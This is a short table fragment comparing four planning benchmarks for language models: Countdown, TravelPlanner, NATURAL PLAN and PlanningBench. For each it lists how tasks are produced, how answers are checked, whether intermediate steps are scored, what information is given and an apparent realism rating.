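| Countdown | Generator, unlimited | Arithmetic, exact | The numbers left after each step | Everything | Very low |
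| TravelPlanner | Fixed set of requests | Programs test each constraint | Not scored | Everything, or only what the agent looks up | High |
| NATURAL PLAN | Fixed set of trips, meetings and calendars | Comparison with a reference solution | Not scored | Everything | Fairly high |
| PlanningBench | Written by language models and corrected by people; 467 test problems | A language model with a checklist | Not scored separately | Everything | High |
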